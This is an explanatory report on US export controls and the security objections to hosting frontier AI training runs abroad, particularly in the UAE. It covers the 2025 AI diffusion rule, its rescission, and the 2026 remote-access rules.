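# Security and sovereignty objections to running frontier training runs outside the United States

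## What is a frontier training run, and why would anyone place one abroad?

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, do these runs, and most of the largest AI data centers are in the United States. Since 2025, governments in the Persian Gulf have offered power, land and money for data centers on the same scale. Members of Congress, national-security analysts and AI safety researchers have objected that frontier training runs should stay in the United States, or should move abroad only on strict terms.

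### What happens in a run

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets these weights. The developer feeds the network data, and an algorithm measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without the training data or the cluster used to train it.

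The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding good answers. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers use their own chips and others rent them, so a run can take place in a building that the developer neither owns nor guards.

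The chips in a frontier training run work in lockstep. In each step, every chip does its share of a calculation, the chips exchange results, and the system updates the weights before the next step begins (Wang, 2026). A step takes as long as its slowest chip, and if one chip drops out, the others wait. Failures are common. *SCOUT*, Wang's paper on tracing faults in large runs, cites a cluster of roughly 10,000 chips that suffered between 100 and 230 critical failures a week.

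Developers therefore save checkpoints. A checkpoint holds the model's current weights, the optimizer state (the training algorithm's running record of earlier adjustments) and whatever else the system needs to resume. After a failure, engineers replace the faulty machine and restart from the last good checkpoint, so a power cut need not ruin a run if a copy survives. The cluster therefore regularly produces complete copies of an unfinished model, which anyone with enough chips and the right software could continue training.

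All this takes a large and steady supply of electricity. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training cluster runs at or near its rated power for several days to several months. Its draw can fall toward a quarter of the full load within seconds when the chips pause to exchange results, but hour by hour it looks to a grid planner like a large factory with constant demand. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. xAI's Colossus 2 follows at about 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800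 on average. The site figures are capacities, with a fair margin of error, and a site need not devote all of its chips to one run.

### Why distance matters for inference and hardly for training

Inference is the running of a trained model to produce output, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Its load rises and falls with the users' day, and the operator cannot put most requests off until power is cheap. Where the users are matters too. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, break the response time for a request into its parts:

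response time = (user to front end) + m × (front end to chips) + queue + computation

Here m is the number of exchanges between the front end, which receives the request, and the chips that run the model. The total delay has to stay within what the user will tolerate. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so chips 3,200 kilometers away add at least 32 milliseconds per round trip. Users won't notice a single delay of that length, but a task that needs forty exchanges because the model keeps calling outside tools is delayed by more than a second. Delays of this size don't matter for an overnight batch job, which can run almost anywhere.

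No user is waiting for an answer during training, so the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, concludes that delays on outside networks are irrelevant and that a run can sit in a remote place far from the model's eventual users. The distance between chips does matter, but it may be less of a constraint than it seems. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* finds it technically feasible to split a 10-gigawatt run across dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart. The engineering would be more complicated, but training time and construction cost would not increase significantly. If that is right, a developer that cannot find enough power at one American site could split the run across several before looking overseas.

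The public case for building data centers in the Gulf relies heavily on proximity to users, which makes it a case for inference. The May 2025 announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), promised "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometers of the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives the same radius. Proximity is a good reason to serve Indian or Kenyan users from Abu Dhabi, but not to train a model there. The case for training there has to rest on power, permits and money.

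Training and inference have begun to overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the algorithm adjusts the weights according to the results, so much of the computation is inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. A site that a developer describes as an inference site could therefore host some of the developer's most sensitive work.

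### Why developers look abroad

The attraction that developers and host governments cite most is time to power, the wait before a new site can draw the electricity it needs. In *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), a commentary in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, the adviser Andrea Zanon points to an American interconnection queue of about 2,300 gigawatts. That figure does not measure the wait for data centers. Mughees and colleagues count 1,312 gigawatts of generation and 749 of storage in the queue at the end of 2025, and note that such counts leave out data centers asking for a connection. The counts do show that new supply arrives slowly.

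It is debatable how slow the United States is to build and power data centers. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, acknowledges that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the country, but ranks the time it takes to get power in the United States among the shortest in the world. This is partly because American developers increasingly build dedicated power plants next to their data centers instead of waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

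Zanon attributes the UAE's advantage more to who plans its energy than to the energy itself. State-backed companies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are building a solar and battery project to deliver one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centers. But the UAE, too, has to build new capacity before it can deliver the power, because five gigawatts of data centers running at full load would add about a quarter to the country's present electricity consumption.

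Permits and local politics are probably stronger reasons to build abroad than grid limits. Brookings describes American communities that object to data centers over power prices, water, land and how few jobs they create. Some counties already have moratoriums on construction, bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing with bipartisan support, and some governors are turning to taxes on data centers' electricity use. In a Gulf monarchy, a developer can negotiate with a single counterpart and get a quick decision.

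A host country can also offer capital. Several frontier developers depend on private investors, and Gulf sovereign wealth funds have taken large positions in AI infrastructure. But a country can invest in a developer without hosting its training runs. The Stargate UAE agreement, for example, included Emirati investment in OpenAI's American sites. Investment gives a developer a reason to train abroad only if the investor makes the location a condition, or if the host subsidizes the site heavily enough to change the developer's cost comparison.

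The dispute centers on the UAE–US AI Campus, a development of up to 5 gigawatts near Abu Dhabi that the two governments announced in May 2025. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, is building it. The campus's first cluster is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt facility that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has authority over the chips. In its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, BIS tried to limit chips and model weights country by country.

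For now the campus is small compared with its American counterparts. Using satellite images from November 2025, Epoch AI expected Stargate UAE to reach 200 megawatts in December 2026, about a fifth of New Carlisle's present capacity, and one gigawatt around the start of 2028. By then Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be expanding toward more than 2.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest AI data center, measured by compute, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A completed 5-gigawatt campus would still exceed any site that Epoch AI now projects. However, Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the UAE is revising the plan after the Iran war, so it is uncertain whether the campus will be built in that form.

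### Five objections that people run together

Critics of such projects tend to group at least five separate problems under the word "security", each with different culprits and remedies. Diversion of chips and attack by a third state threaten any data center full of advanced hardware. Theft of weights, interference by the host and loss of US control can also arise at any such site, but they are more serious when the site holds a frontier training run.

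A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group, an employee with access, or the host government itself could steal the weights by copying them. Copying leaves the building intact, and the developer may never find out. Inference sites are exposed too, since they need the weights to run the model. A training site also holds the newest model, often months before release, as checkpoints from which a thief could continue the run. The training data and the developer's software are likely to be close by.

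Diversion is the transfer of controlled chips to a buyer or country for which BIS did not license them, whatever the chips were computing before. Brookings observes that a standalone Nvidia H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. People often confuse diversion with remote access, in which a customer in another country uses the chips over a network while the chips stay in place. When the campus was announced, the UAE pledged to prevent diversion, and the two governments promised stricter checks on customers. Those promises address smuggling and remote access, but they do little to protect against the host itself or a missile attack.

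The host government controls the land, the power grid and the law, so it could cut the power, compel a company to disclose data, or order it to change how the site operates. Brookings notes that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which do not always match American interests. An inference operator facing such a disruption can often send requests to another site. A training run is harder to keep going, because a stall in one part of the cluster holds up all the rest. Tampering might be harder to notice than a stall. Wang describes how a chip that silently returns a wrong number can spread the error to healthy chips and into saved checkpoints. His subject is faulty hardware, but a saboteur could aim for the same effect.

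Neither the host nor the developer controls whether a third state attacks a data center. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services cloud facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, and a data center can become a target even when no frontier run is under way. If an attack interrupted a run, a checkpoint stored in another country would save most of the completed computation but would not replace the cluster. Brookings adds that no agreement with a host can guarantee a building's physical safety.

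The United States could lose control even without theft, sabotage or a hostile host country. If a large enough share of American AI compute is in one foreign country, that country's government gains leverage in any later dispute, because moving the compute elsewhere would be slow and expensive. A single modest site gives it little leverage. The concern grows with the total compute there, especially the big training clusters, which are the hardest to rebuild. Brookings compares the danger to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but judges that AI infrastructure is unlikely ever to become so concentrated.

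Brookings does not conclude from any of this that foreign hosting is unacceptable. It asks which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It rejects a blanket yes or no because American companies already run AI data centers overseas and users there benefit from them. Its paper is the first in a series and mostly lays out unresolved questions. The paper is part of a project with funding from Google's philanthropic arm.

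## How did the 2025 AI diffusion rule limit where compute could go?

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI diffusion rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule limited how many advanced chips a country could receive, how much of its compute a company could place abroad, and where a developer could train or store the most capable models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows how well the limits would have worked. They still show how much compute abroad the Bureau considered too much, and why.

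### Three tiers of countries

Earlier US controls tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and other countries of concern. The diffusion rule targeted clusters in any country that were large enough to train a frontier model. It required a license to export advanced chips anywhere, but relaxed that requirement for some destinations and buyers. Commentators describe three tiers, although the rule itself used lists of countries.

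The top tier was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier was Macau and Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule kept the existing strict controls on this tier.

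The middle tier covered all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation. The tier included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Singapore and Poland.

The rule's limits depended on a company's nationality as well as its location. BIS determined nationality by where the ultimate parent had its headquarters, so the French subsidiary of an Emirati company did not count as French. BIS pointed to credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the controls did not cover.

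### How many chips a country could receive

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a score for each chip, and added up the scores of all the chips in an order or a country:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The White House fact sheet on the rule expressed the limits as numbers of advanced GPUs, the processors that most developers use for AI. Its figures imply a performance score of about 15,800 per GPU, or roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A newer chip with twice the score would have counted twice as much toward a limit.

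| Route to chips in the middle tier | What the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Approximate GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license | One owner, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, after government assurances | One country, 2025 to 2027 | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
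| Universal validated end user | One company worldwide | Shares of the company's own compute | Depends on the company |

The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall under the small-order exemption, especially those from universities and hospitals. The exemption was too small for frontier training, because 1,700 GPUs sustaining 40 percent of their peak speed would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for an advanced model. A company could not exceed the limit by ordering through several subsidiaries, because BIS added up everything that went to the same ultimate parent.

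Above that size a buyer needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval until the country reached its national cap, and refuse applications after that. A government that gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap doubled. Chips that went to validated end users did not count against the cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so the cap did not limit the total number of AI chips in a country.

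A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance, so it does not need a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the diffusion rule split it into two types. One type, national status, covered one company in one country. Several companies in the same country could hold it, each with its own allowance, so a country with three approved companies could in principle have reached nearly a million GPUs by 2027. BIS set the allowances to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size that it expected the most advanced models to need.

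Universal status was for companies headquartered in the top tier, such as the big American cloud providers. One approval let a company build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier, as long as it told BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. The status set no fixed cap on the number of chips, but it limited where the company could put them.

### The location shares, with an example

The limits on location are in the conditions for validated end users, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, reproduces in full. Let T be the combined TPP of all the advanced chips that a company owns, including those of its parents and subsidiaries. The company could place:

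- at most 0.07 × T in any one middle-tier country;
- at most 0.25 × T in all countries outside the top tier together;
- at most 0.50 × T outside the United States, if its headquarters were there.

Summaries of the rule correctly give these figures as 7, 25 and 50 percent, but they tend to leave out that T covers only chips the company owns. A developer that rented most of its compute would have had a small T, and the percentages would have applied mainly to the company it rented from.

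The shares also applied only to companies that had obtained universal status. An American company without it would have needed licenses, and according to BIS's example, the chips would then have counted against the host country's cap. The regulation also gave applicants headquartered in the top tier a presumption of approval, but left unclear what would happen once the host country's cap was full.

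A US company with universal status and one million identical chips in total could have kept up to 500,000 of them outside the United States. Up to 250,000 of those could have been outside the top tier of countries, including up to 70,000 in the UAE. To use the full 250,000, the company would have had to build in at least four middle-tier countries. If it already owned a million chips elsewhere and bought new ones for Abu Dhabi, it could have put about 75,000 there, because the new chips would also have counted toward its total. To have 500,000 of its own chips at a site in the UAE, it would have needed more than seven million worldwide.

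On size alone, the company could have done its largest run in the UAE only if the run needed no more than 7 percent of the company's chips. Suppose the run would occupy 200,000 chips for 100 days in Texas. On the 70,000 chips allowed in the UAE, the same computation would take about 286 days, a long wait when competitors release new models every few months. But at 40 percent of peak speed, 70,000 GPUs of the kind the White House used for its conversions would pass 10^26 operations in about six weeks. The 7 percent limit would therefore have kept the company's largest run out of the UAE while still allowing frontier-scale training there.

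A separate condition would have barred validated end users from training a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside the top tier without authorization from BIS. The company in the example would therefore have needed BIS's approval to place its largest run in the UAE, even if the run needed only 10,000 chips. The words "in part" would also have ruled out splitting a run between Texas and Abu Dhabi without that approval. The condition applied to national validated end users too, so an Emirati company with 320,000 GPUs would still have needed American permission to train a frontier model in its own country.

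Inference was exempt, and so was fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) up to 25 percent of the original training operations. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, another 10^26 operations of fine-tuning would have been allowed in the UAE. The fine-tuning exemption could have become large as post-training grew, depending on what BIS accepted as fine-tuning.

The rule allowed the largest training run to take place outside the United States, as long as it stayed in a top-tier country. American companies with universal status had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but such a company could have put 500,000 chips in Norway or Japan and trained its best model there. The White House nonetheless promoted the rule as "keeping frontier training at home".

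### The control on model weights

The rule created a new export control category for the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Export law had not previously controlled model weights in their own right. BIS chose training compute as a proxy for capability and conceded that better measures might emerge.

The text shows how to count the operations. For a simple network with N weights, processing one data point takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D data points therefore takes:

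operations = 6 × N × D

A model with a trillion weights, all active in every calculation, would cross 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion data points. Fine-tuning also counted toward the total.

The threshold would also have risen as open-weight models improved, because BIS exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model, which anyone could already download. BIS also exempted all open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being.

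Developers could not have avoided the rule's control on model weights by training abroad, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its jurisdiction to weights produced in other countries on chips subject to US export rules. Nearly every frontier run outside China uses such chips.

A company based outside the top tier would have faced a presumption of denial if it applied to receive controlled weights, because after a single leak, whoever had the weights could copy them and pass them on indefinitely. But a top-tier company could hold its weights in a middle-tier country without a license if the facility met the security conditions. These required only that a top-tier company own or operate the facility, so a building that G42 owned and an American company ran could have qualified.

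The rule would have allowed finished frontier weights to be stored in Abu Dhabi but barred training them there. If theft were the only concern, this would be hard to defend, because stolen weights are equally useful whether they are taken from a training site or a storage site. BIS explained that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Training does not need to happen near customers. Keeping large training clusters out of the middle tier was also meant to keep the means of producing the next model in places BIS trusted.

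### What an approved site had to do

Approved sites had to meet many security conditions. Data centers had to satisfy FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Core server areas could not have windows, and sites needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators also needed mechanisms to detect tampering and a procedure to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

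Controlled weights had to be on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data. The operator also had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection, to make copying the weights impractical even for an attacker who had broken in. If a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months (about 63 kilobytes a second for a model whose weights fill one terabyte), the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface built for a specific task, such as answering users' requests.

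The rules for staff and suppliers were mainly aimed at China. Operators had to run a program against insider threats and could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a bottom-tier country. They also could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in those countries. Twice a year they had to report their chips' locations to BIS, and applicants for national status had to show that they could verify those locations, for instance by timing how long a signal took to reach a nearby secure server. BIS could inspect records and withdraw approval.

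On paper, these conditions addressed theft and diversion thoroughly, but they offered much less protection against the host government. The anti-seizure procedure came closest, though a private operator could do little with it against a state that had decided to take the building. The political arrangement between the two governments gave stronger protection, because national status depended on it. If either government cancelled the arrangement, BIS could revoke the status of companies in that country. The location shares also helped by limiting what any one company could lose in one place.

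### Why the drafters wanted frontier training kept close

BIS started from the view that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls. It thought the danger was greatest for frontier models. If stolen or diverted, such models could help an adversary's military, support cyberattacks, or help people without expertise build biological or chemical weapons. Developers build in safeguards against these uses, but someone who has a model's weights can remove those safeguards more easily.

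The rule was also meant to make the newest weights and the largest clusters spread in stages, so that officials and developers would have time to understand each generation of models and work out protections before it reached more countries. This is why the national allowances trailed the frontier by a year. The staged spread is probably the part of the rule closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, since it would be useful even if no adversary ever stole anything.

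The White House argued that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology". But BIS also wrote that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and that the world would miss much of the benefit of AI if trusted foreign companies could not get chips. The percentages were a compromise between these aims. BIS said it derived the national allowances from estimates of how fast training clusters would grow. It gave no comparable derivation for the 7 and 25 percent shares, which look more like negotiated numbers.

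### The objections, and how well they hold up

Some industry leaders predicted that the rule would damage American competitiveness, while others praised its limits on what could reach adversaries, according to *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, argued that the rule would put officials in charge of ordinary commercial sales and weaken the American lead it was meant to protect. Oracle argued that it would shrink the market open to American cloud companies and leave the rest to Chinese competitors. Microsoft accepted the security standards but wanted the limits on quantity removed. It warned that friendly countries in the middle tier would stop trusting American supply and turn to China. All three companies had revenue at stake, so their claims need checking, but they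 could still be right.

Middle-tier governments mostly objected to their own placement. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier and 17, including Poland, were not, although the EU is meant to be a single market. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The rule's defenders could argue that its limits were looser than they sounded, because small orders were exempt, a cooperative government could double its cap, and approved companies fell outside the cap altogether. That argument is fair for hospitals and universities but less convincing for a country planning a large AI industry, because approval brought audits, ownership checks and a permanent one-year lag, all at Washington's discretion.

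Whether customers would have turned to China depends on how many good AI chips China could spare for export, and the companies did not show that it could supply a market of this size. The Trump administration took the possibility seriously, and on the day it abandoned the rule, BIS warned that buying or using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export law.

These objections apply more to the chip caps than to the training condition. A bank in Warsaw that wants to use an American model needs inference, which the rule left largely unrestricted. The companies' argument about power and land was stronger. If the United States could not build fast enough, a limit on sites abroad would slow American developers. But 18 allied countries were open to them, so they would have had to show that the shortage extended to Canada, Norway and Australia.

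### The withdrawal of May 13, 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the rule in practice with *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The agency argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. It also argued that the rule would have harmed relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule. It gave no date for the replacement and did not describe its contents, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues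 Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025).

The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, with a later date for compliance. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the announcement did not amend the regulations, so the worldwide license requirement stayed in them. In July 2026, the Federal Register's entry for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still listed it as an interim final rule and linked it to a planned rescission on the government's regulatory agenda.

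The location shares were conditions of a status that BIS no longer planned to administer under the rule, so an American company could plan a site in the UAE without keeping it below 7 percent of its compute or keeping half of its chips at home. The bar on training controlled models outside the top tier lapsed with them. The control on model weights remained in the text, but BIS had promised not to enforce that either, so the rule no longer prevented a developer from moving closed weights to a site in the Gulf.

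This left developers with less certainty than a repeal would have, because an agency can quickly change its enforcement policy during the years it takes to build and pay for a large site. The older license requirements for shipping advanced chips to the Gulf did not depend on the diffusion rule, so BIS still decided whether a campus in Abu Dhabi would get its chips.

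## What US rules now apply to training abroad?

As of the end of 2026, no US rule limits where a developer may train a model. The diffusion rule would have, but BIS formally deleted it in November 2026. US rules still control where advanced chips go and who can use them. An American developer can therefore train in much of the world without asking permission, but needs it in most of the Gulf.

### Which destinations need a license

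BIS made the deletion in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19 and is open for comment until January 19, 2027. The rule ended the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and restored the older requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Group D:5 is the arms-embargo list. Group D:1 lists countries of national-security concern, and Group D:4, for missile proliferation, has long included Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The rule also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

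The UAE's status is less clear. In July, BIS (2026) moved it from Group D:4 to the more favored Group A:5. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) nonetheless lists the UAE among the destinations that need a license, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. BIS's summary of the November rule lists the other five countries but not the UAE.

| Destination of the chips | Does an American developer need a license for its own site? |
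|---|---|
| Countries outside the controlled groups, such as Canada, Norway and Japan | No |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | No, if the supplier reports to BIS every month |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes on Holland & Knight's reading, unless all parties have prior approval |
| Countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Macau and Group D:5, including China | Yes |

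Under the second row, an American company can build a training cluster of any size in those five countries without a license, even though BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The supplier has to tell BIS who the parties and their parent companies are, how many chips are being sent, and where, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exclusion depends on the final recipient or end user being American, so a developer that rents chips from a Malaysian owner would probably want BIS's view before relying on it.

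Weights are now easier to export than chips. Sending a checkpoint to a company's own site abroad is still an export, because the export regulations cover transmissions out of the United States even within one firm. But the November rule removed the diffusion rule's control on the weights of closed models, along with the provision that extended US jurisdiction to weights produced abroad. A developer can ordinarily copy a checkpoint from Texas to its own cluster in Norway without a license, unless the Commerce Department has restricted that model, as it did with two models in June 2026.

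### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers

BIS may have accidentally created a loophole when it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025. Since November 2023, it had required a license to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer operated. The diffusion rule moved that requirement, for the main data center chips, into its own worldwide licensing section. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters did not know whether BIS had suspended the older requirement along with the new section. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license.

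A year later, an unsigned paper circulated in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS responded within days, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). BIS (2026) explained in its May 31 guidance that the requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers predated the diffusion rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. Data center operators who already had such chips could keep using and servicing them until further notice.

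Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips sold in the meantime. One industry source told Reuters that the total was in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought that Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way, "very likely at scale". Nvidia replied that the guidance changed nothing for it, because a letter from the Commerce Department already barred it from such sales. Both accounts could be true if the sellers were server makers or resellers that had not received such a letter.

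The guidance changed nothing for an American developer planning its own site abroad, because whether it applies depends on who owns the buyer, regardless of how many chips are involved.

### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

In June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic says a preview version of its strongest model found serious security flaws in all the leading operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), that kind of capability reportedly prompted the directive.

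Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost service, and their contracts gave them no recourse. The department did authorize release to specific trusted partners, according to a note by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

The directive dealt with models that customers were already using, so applying it to an unfinished model in a foreign data center requires some inference. Its wording focused more on who received a model than on where they received it. Giving a model to a foreign engineer in California required a license, and giving the weights to a foreign technician in Abu Dhabi presumably would too. If the department issued an order of the same scope during a training run abroad, the developer would have to deny local staff, the landlord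 and the host government access to the weights, or pause the run until it had licenses.

Training in the United States would not remove this problem, because American developers employ many foreign researchers. But a developer can revoke a researcher's access in an afternoon, while recovering a checkpoint stored abroad could require cooperation from a government the directive does not bind.

The department has shown that it can restrict a named model within days without first writing a general rule, whether or not that directive is still in force. A developer that reads the November rule as permission to keep its weights anywhere would be relying on the department not to do this again. That risk is probably greatest for the most capable models, which frontier training runs produce.

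### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent access to them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as US controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, and data centers there sold computing time to customers in China.

BIS (2026) described its rule on remote access to advanced AI chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency's own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. [Both sources and the quotation need to be verified before publication.]

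A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives companies from Macau or the D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP is the performance score that BIS adds up across chips, and 12 million is about 758 Nvidia H100s, or five racks of newer GB200 systems. The threshold is far below frontier scale. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites that it runs as one pool.

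The supplier must also find out who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers indirect arrangements, such as a Singaporean firm renting chips to train a model for a Chinese firm. It still applies after the chips are delivered, so an operator that later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold needs a license even if it had no part in importing the hardware. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The main exemption is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content.

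None of this applies to an American developer that trains its own models on a site it doesn't share. Sharing a site is riskier. Suppose a landlord in Malaysia houses 100,000 H100s for an American developer and rents another 1,000 in the same data center to a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips total nearly 16 million TPP. As the rule is worded, anyone who knows this would need a license to ship more chips to that data center, including chips for the American tenant. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for data centers that American companies operate. A developer abroad therefore has good reason to insist on being the only tenant, or at least on the right to know who the others are.

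The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It would not stop the same Chinese company from renting the same 1,000 chips in Texas.

It is unclear whether BIS had the authority to do all this. The agency used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now calls the new control a logical extension of the old one, arguing that a company should not be able to rent hardware it is not allowed to buy. That argument is hard to fault as policy, but it doesn't establish that the statute allows the control.

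BIS also maintains that its 2023 control already covered chips bought for a data center where a Chinese company remotely used more than half the compute. It suggests that violators report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deals contestable. A successful lawsuit could remove the remote-access control but leave the five-country requirement in place, because that requirement governs physical shipments, which BIS has traditionally regulated.

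### What could still stop a run abroad

In 2025 BIS promised a replacement for the diffusion rule, and the November rule is the closest to one so far. On December 1, both Holland & Knight and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) presented it as the rule companies must now follow. The rule contains no national caps, location shares or conditions on where companies train their most capable models.

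An American developer could now place a training run that needs 200,000 chips in Norway without a license, or in Malaysia with monthly reports from its supplier. In Saudi Arabia, the chips would need a license, which BIS could refuse or grant with conditions, possibly including limits on what the chips compute. Such a limit could keep a frontier run out of a particular site, but it would bind only the parties to that license.

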